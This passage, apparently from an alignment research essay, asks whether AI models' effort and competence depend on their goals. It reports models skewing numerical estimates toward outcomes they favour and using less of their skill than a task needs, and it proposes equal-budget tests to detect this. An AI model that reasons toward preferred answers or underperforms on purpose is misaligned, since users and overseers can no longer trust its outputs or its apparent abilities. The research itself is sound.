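Betley and colleagues conclude that the models' preferences usually explain the picks better than concern for the user does, but they can't rule out the second explanation. For Claude Opus 4.8, one of the two models whose bias fell with effort, concern for the user is the better explanation. One of the five rating prompts also asked how much the model would like *the user* to do the activity, so the preference ratings aren't purely about the model.

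Another of their experiments shows models reasoning towards the outcome they prefer. The models had to estimate obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates should fall on each side half the time. The most biased models gave estimates on the good cause's side about 90% of the time.

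Most models wrote longer traces, with more separate estimates, when their first estimate fell on the bad side of the bet. Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort finished on the good side 92% of the time when it started there and 48% of the time when it started on the bad side, so it was six times as likely to switch from bad to good as from good to bad. Betley and colleagues tried the bet in both directions, so an unbiased reasoner should have switched equally often each way. In every model, the final answer was more biased than the first estimate.

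Even so, three Claude models were less biased at maximum effort than at high effort on these questions. Both findings can be true if a higher setting makes the model more careful overall, but a favoured answer still makes it stop reasoning sooner at any given setting. An agent that cared about the donation and disliked reasoning would behave this way, because it has more to gain from reconsidering an estimate that favours the outcome it doesn't want. A model with no effort cost would also behave this way if it treated favoured numbers as more convincing and stopped once it reached high confidence. In either case, the disfavoured result made the models reason for longer.

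## Can a model's goals be separated from its competence if effort depends on the goal?

An agent that tries harder for some goals will look more capable at the ones it favours. Claude Opus 4.8 may be an example, since it kept retrying a failed payment for longer when it rated the recipient highly. If many minds work this way, one might doubt that abilities and goals are separate. How serious this doubt is depends on what kind of separation one is claiming.

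### Which agents could exist, and which could change goals

The best-known claim that goals can be separated from competence is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom reasons that a search for good plans can serve any goal, so a highly intelligent machine could devote itself to counting grains of sand.

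He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A goal may also have to be connected to how an agent makes decisions before it counts as the agent's own. The thesis is about which minds are logically possible, so it leaves open how hard they would be to build.

People think better about what they care about, but this doesn't refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. To refute it, someone would have to find a final goal that no highly intelligent agent could pursue. A teenager who can't concentrate on chemistry may work out the consequences of a football transfer in great detail. But she doesn't want good chemistry marks for their own sake, and if effort is costly, she also wants to avoid effort. Neglecting chemistry may therefore serve her actual goals quite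 well, and it doesn't show that there is a goal no highly intelligent agent could pursue.

Stronger versions of the thesis are easier to challenge. *The Obliqueness Thesis* (Taylor, 2024) quotes one from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which giving an intelligent agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond that of computing how to achieve it. Taylor takes this to imply that a program for the whole agent needs to be only about as long as a program for the intelligence plus a description of the goal. If interests and abilities depend on each other, each new goal would also require changes to the abilities.

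In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposes a practical version, which he calls retargeting the search. Researchers would find the search process inside a trained AI, find the AI's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, and connect the two. This assumes that the network represents the concept in a recognisable form and contains a general search process that accepts many different goals. A route planner has such a process, because the same procedure finds a route to any destination the user enters.

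In the comments, a critic doubted that researchers could easily retarget an adult human, even with complete access to the person's brain. Wentworth expected that they basically could. He pointed to a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. But he added that a person with one target wired in would be quite unlike a normal human, since most people spend little time deliberately searching for anything.

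Much of the disagreement was about shortcuts. The critic argued that an efficient search relies on shortcuts made for its particular goal, so researchers who changed the goal would have to change the shortcuts too. Wentworth replied that good shortcuts often depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, is a useful guide in a maze wherever the exit is. Another commenter pointed to the chess program Stockfish, which combines a general search with specialised rules for judging which positions are likely to win. If its goal were instead to get as many pawns as possible, those rules and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. *Orthogonality is Expensive* treats the matter as a trade-off, in which complete generality takes too many resources and different designs fall short of it by different amounts.

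The commenter who raised Stockfish also observed that people can set out to make large cubes of iron but are much better at seeking status. This is probably true because people try harder at gaining status and have practised it all their lives. These two reasons are easy to confuse. Someone offered a fortune for an iron cube would give it their full attention within minutes but would still lack ten years' experience of metalwork.

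### Three ways effort could depend on a goal

To keep trying and ability apart, suppose that an agent's performance depends on its competence and on the computation it spends, t, and that the computation may in turn depend on the goal:

score = f(competence, t), where t = g(problem, stated value of success, subject of the goal)

The earlier budget example supplies a possible f. The chance of success there was 1 − exp(−t/τ), with τ as the difficulty of the problem for a particular agent, so a more competent agent has a smaller τ on the same problem. If the agent always chooses the best budget, and that budget is above zero, its score works out as

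score = 1 − λτ/V

The score therefore rises with competence and with the value of success, V, and falls as the penalty per token, λ, increases. Two equally competent agents can score differently if their goals differ in value.

Suppose an agent has two goals, A and B, that require the same skills. For both, τ is 5 and λ is 0.05, as in one row of the earlier table. Success at A is worth 1, and success at B is worth 0.5 until someone raises it to 1. The scores below depend on what determines the agent's effort.

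| What effort depends on | Score on A | Score on B | B after its value rises to 1 | B with the budget A gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone (6,900 tokens for either goal) | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| The stated value of success (the best budget) | 75% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| The subject as well (at most 2,000 tokens on B) | 75% | 33% | 33% | 75% |

If effort does not depend on the goal, the agent applies the same procedure to both problems, and swapping one goal for the other changes neither the effort nor the score.

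If an agent's effort depends only on how much success is worth, it can pursue goal B as well as goal A, and it does so when the two are worth the same. When B is worth less, the agent puts in less effort and does worse, which someone who looked only at the scores might mistake for lower ability. A developer who replaced A with an entirely new goal of equal value would get the same effort, so goals remain replaceable. This holds only if the agent acts on the stated value, which it may not do when promised fifty cents.

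Effort that depends on the subject is closer to the case of the teenager and her chemistry. The agent in the last row skimps on B regardless of the reward. Tedium aversion and value leakage suggest that some models may be like this to a degree, and people certainly are. Most real cases are probably milder than a fixed cap. If the agent's effort cost per token were merely twice as high on B, the formula shows that doubling V would cancel the difference exactly.

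Even the fixed cap is a problem for separating goals from competence only if nobody can undo it from outside. Such a cap is hard to undo in people. A teacher can keep a student at her desk for two hours but can't make her think about chemistry the whole time. The people who run a model have more direct controls, including thinking budgets, effort settings and changes to its activations. If one of these raises the score on B to 75%, as in the last column, then the agent already had the competence but wasn't using it, and B can replace A with one further adjustment.

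Suppose researchers follow Wentworth's plan and make B the agent's final goal, but the habit of skimping on B's subject is stored elsewhere in the network. The agent would then pursue B above everything else and still think too little about it, much like people who badly want to get their finances in order but never open their bills. Researchers who retarget a search may therefore have to find and change the allocation policy as well as the goal.

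### Giving both goals the same budget

An experimenter could measure how much of a model's performance gap between two goals comes from allocation, meaning how many tokens it spends on each. For example, a model might score 80% on problems when they serve goal A, using 8,000 tokens on average, and 65% when they serve goal B, using 4,000. The experimenter would then have it use 8,000 tokens for B as well. A score near 80% would mean that the gap came from allocation, since the model could do the work but had been stopping early. A score near 65% would mean that the gap had another cause, perhaps a missing skill or the way the model uses its tokens.

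The problems must be the same for both goals, or at least equally hard. The simplest way is to keep each calculation identical and change only its purpose. If the score on B rose well above 80%, B's problems were probably easier. The prompts should also be equally long, because *Reasoning Shift* found that irrelevant text alone can shorten a trace.

With 200 problems for each goal, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so chance would rarely produce a gap of 15 points. An intermediate result, such as a score of 72% for B, would be harder to interpret. It would suggest that allocation explains about half of the gap, but it would take several times as many problems to be confident that the remaining eight points were not due to chance.

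Raising the model's thinking budget isn't enough, because the model has to write all 8,000 tokens. The experimenter would have to append words like "Wait" when the model tries to finish, use a higher effort setting, or steer the activations that affect length. Matching lengths on each problem would also help, since two sets of traces can have the same average length while one has most of its tokens in a few hopeless cases.

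Cutting A's traces off at 4,000 tokens is easier to enforce but less fair. A trace that would have run to 8,000 tokens may be only halfway through its argument at that point, whereas B's traces end at about 4,000 tokens because B has finished. A would probably score below 65% for this reason alone.

The test doesn't show why the model wrote less for B. The model may place less value on B, or it may expect thinking about B to help less. Taylor argues that behaviour often can't distinguish these, because one can raise the probability an agent gives to some state of the world, lower the value of outcomes there in proportion, and predict exactly the same choices. In the earlier stopping example, a 20% chance of a solution worth 1 justifies as much work as a 10% chance of a solution worth 2. An equal budget removes the effect of both, so the experimenter can learn whether the model was competent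 at B without knowing why it wrote less.

### Do models use the abilities they have?

The nearest thing to this test that researchers have run is the work of Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal, and they measure it as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance)

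A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it didn't solve the task perfectly, and a score of 0 means it did no better than choosing at random. A weak model can therefore score higher than a strong one.

Separating a model's goals from its competence is difficult because it requires knowing how well the model would do if it fully used its capabilities. Everitt and colleagues estimate this by breaking a task into parts and testing each part separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from a set of three, four or five. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10% of the block's height.

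1. In a separate task, the model measured a single block and stated its height. The researchers recorded how far off it was.
2. They simulated the tower task 10,000 times. Each time they added randomly chosen errors from the first step to the true heights and picked the two blocks that then seemed tallest. The average gives the performance with full use of the model's measuring skill.
3. They also simulated picking two blocks at random.
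4. They compared both averages with the towers the model really built.

With five blocks, two chosen at random add up to 15 cm on average, and the two tallest to 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's measuring skill is good enough for an average of 17.4 cm, but its actual towers average 16.6 cm. Its score is 1.6/2.4, or about 0.67. (These model figures are invented.)

A second task was meant to require hard thinking. The model was given the heights of the blocks and had to divide them into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. The researchers separately tested how well it could list arrangements, evaluate them and choose the best. In a third task it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks.

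Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, and their shortfall on the tasks that involved measuring was small enough that it may not be real.

The largest shortfalls came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when the measurement was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most models then failed to choose the best blocks, so they had taken too few readings, even though choosing the tallest blocks takes less precision than stating a height. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and went ahead without them. Four readings instead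 of one would have halved the typical error.

The effect also appeared in building. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly when that was their only job, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers. The researchers found that the length of the conversation didn't explain the drop in measurement quality.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks. The order was also similar on a test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. So a model's tendency to use its abilities may be fairly general, though all these tests involved stacking blocks.

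Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, its towers were far worse than its measuring skill would have allowed. If the only reason for the shortfall were that the prompt gave the task little importance, encouragement should have helped more, though a phrase in a prompt is a weak way to change what success is worth.

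These results show that a model can have a skill and use less of it than a task needs. They don't show that effort depends on what the goal is about, because every goal was to build a tower, and the tasks varied in size rather than purpose. The thinking task was also fairly easy, since five blocks can form two towers in only 15 ways, and several models got full marks on it. The researchers tried reasoning models but left them out because those models often invented the environment's replies. The study therefore provides little evidence about reasoning length. All eight models it included are also old by 2026 standards.

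The method could also miss a model that holds back on every task. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks take less motivation than long ones, so a model's performance on the parts of a task reveals its true ability. If the model in the example had been just as careless in the separate measuring task, its estimated ability might have been 16.6 cm instead of 17.4, and it would have scored a perfect 1. Performance dropped between short and long tasks, which suggests that the assumption is at least partly right. But they acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short, a goal that would compete with precision in any task, much as saving energy competes with an animal's other goals.

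*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a broader problem for measures that compare an agent with the best it could do. When an agent can't influence a goal, none of its actions is better than any other, so a careless definition counts it as perfectly directed towards that goal. The formula above then becomes zero divided by zero. Asking whether a model uses its competence therefore makes sense only where it has some.

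Later work has tried to examine the model's internals as well as its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of different sizes to reach a goal square. It made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Judged by success alone, the model would seem less committed to its goal on those grids, but they may simply have been harder.

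They then rotated or mirrored the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, all of which kept the difficulty the same. None of these changes had a detectable effect. Swapping the start and the goal is retargeting on a very small scale, and the model's competence carried over to the new target. But the squares are much alike, so the model had no reason to favour one target over the other.

When Arghal and colleagues added a key that opened nothing to the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. A goal-like object can evidently draw some of a model's effort away from its given goal.

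They also trained probes on the model's activations and recovered a rough map that included the positions of the model and the goal. This could make the equal-budget test more informative. If a model fails at B while its activations still represent B accurately, it probably hasn't lost track of what it was supposed to do, and the failure more likely comes from its planning or effort.

### What an equal budget doesn't equalise

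A fixed budget controls how many tokens a model writes but not how it uses them. In the invented example, the model might fill its extra 4,000 tokens for B by restating its answer, and its score would then stay near 65% even if it had the skill to do better. A rise to 80% is therefore good evidence that the model had the skill, because padding could hardly produce it, but a score that stays at 65% leaves open whether the model lacks the skill or isn't applying it.

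An experimenter could narrow this down by changing the goal halfway through the reasoning. They would cut off the traces the model wrote for B at 4,000 tokens, replace the purpose stated in the prompt with A's, and let the model continue to 8,000. Other copies of the same traces would continue to 8,000 with B's purpose still in place. If the copies with A's purpose reach 80% and the others stay at 65%, the model has the skill and B's purpose is suppressing it. Changing the goal would then restore the model's performance, even though adding tokens would not.

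Even then, the goals would be separable from competence in a sense, since describing the work differently restores the performance. Separating them would be harder if the model could tell what the work was really for however it was described. Nobody has reported this result for reasoning length, and it would be much better evidence that goals and competence are entangled than a difference in the number of tokens.

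Computation may also differ when token counts are equal. A looped model can run more loops on some tokens than on others, so an experimenter would have to equalise the loops too. Some reasoning can move from the trace into the final answer, as happened slightly in AdaptThink. In tasks with tools, much of the effort consists of actions. The models that measured each block only once were taking fewer readings, and a count of reasoning tokens could easily have missed this.

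A deeper objection is that how hard a model worked on each kind of problem during training may have affected what it learned. Its competence would then depend partly on its past effort, whereas the discussion so far has treated competence as a fixed quantity that the model uses more or less of.

When the reward depends only on correctness, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Suppose it reasons at length on problems about one subject and briefly on equally hard problems about another, and that long attempts succeed 10% of the time and short ones 1% of the time (these figures are again invented). With groups of 16 attempts, the size DeepSeek used, a group of long attempts contains at least one success 81% of the time, and a group of short attempts only 15% of the time. The model would learn from problems about the first subject more than five times as often.

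After enough training, the difference in effort would become a difference in competence. The model would have practised useful methods on one subject and not on the other, so the gap would remain even with equal budgets, and the test would correctly show a difference in competence. People who enjoy a subject get better at it in much the same way, which is probably the best reason to think that human abilities and interests are hard to separate.

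This argument comes from how the training works rather than from experiments, and several things could weaken it. Many skills carry over between subjects. A model that learns to check its arithmetic on a charity's accounts can also check an arms dealer's, so only the skills specific to the neglected subject should suffer. Short attempts can also teach efficiency, as when L1's training made short traces more accurate. And a developer who noticed the problem could make the model reason at length on the neglected subject during training, just as AdaptThink made its model start half of its attempts with an empty trace.

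One could test the argument by training two copies of the same model on the same problems, half about one subject and half about another. One copy would have a tight limit on its reasoning about the first subject, and the other would have the same limit on the second. After training, both copies would get the same reasoning budget for both subjects. If each did worse on the subject where it had been limited, the limits during training would have caused a gap in competence.

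Taylor's wider view fits this possibility. Taylor denies both that goals are independent of intelligence in the strong sense and that all intelligent agents converge on the same goals. In this account, agents have parts that are neither purely values nor purely beliefs. The human brain, for example, may contain something like a learned estimate of how good each action is, which mixes built-in preferences with experience. A model's allocation policy could well be such a part. It reflects what the model has learned about which problems benefit from further thought, and possibly also what it favours, and it may be impossible to cleanly remove one and keep the other.

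This is consistent with Bostrom's thesis, since a developer could have trained the same network with the favoured and neglected subjects reversed. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes to give a finished model a new goal and keep all of its competence. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's proposal thought that a retargeted AI could pursue its new goal inefficiently and still do well enough. The commenter who had brought up Stockfish expected a far larger handicap, more like using an outdated machine learning method against a modern one. Further training on the new goal could reduce the handicap, so goals and competence might still be separable, but the model would have to relearn some of what it had learned for the old goal.
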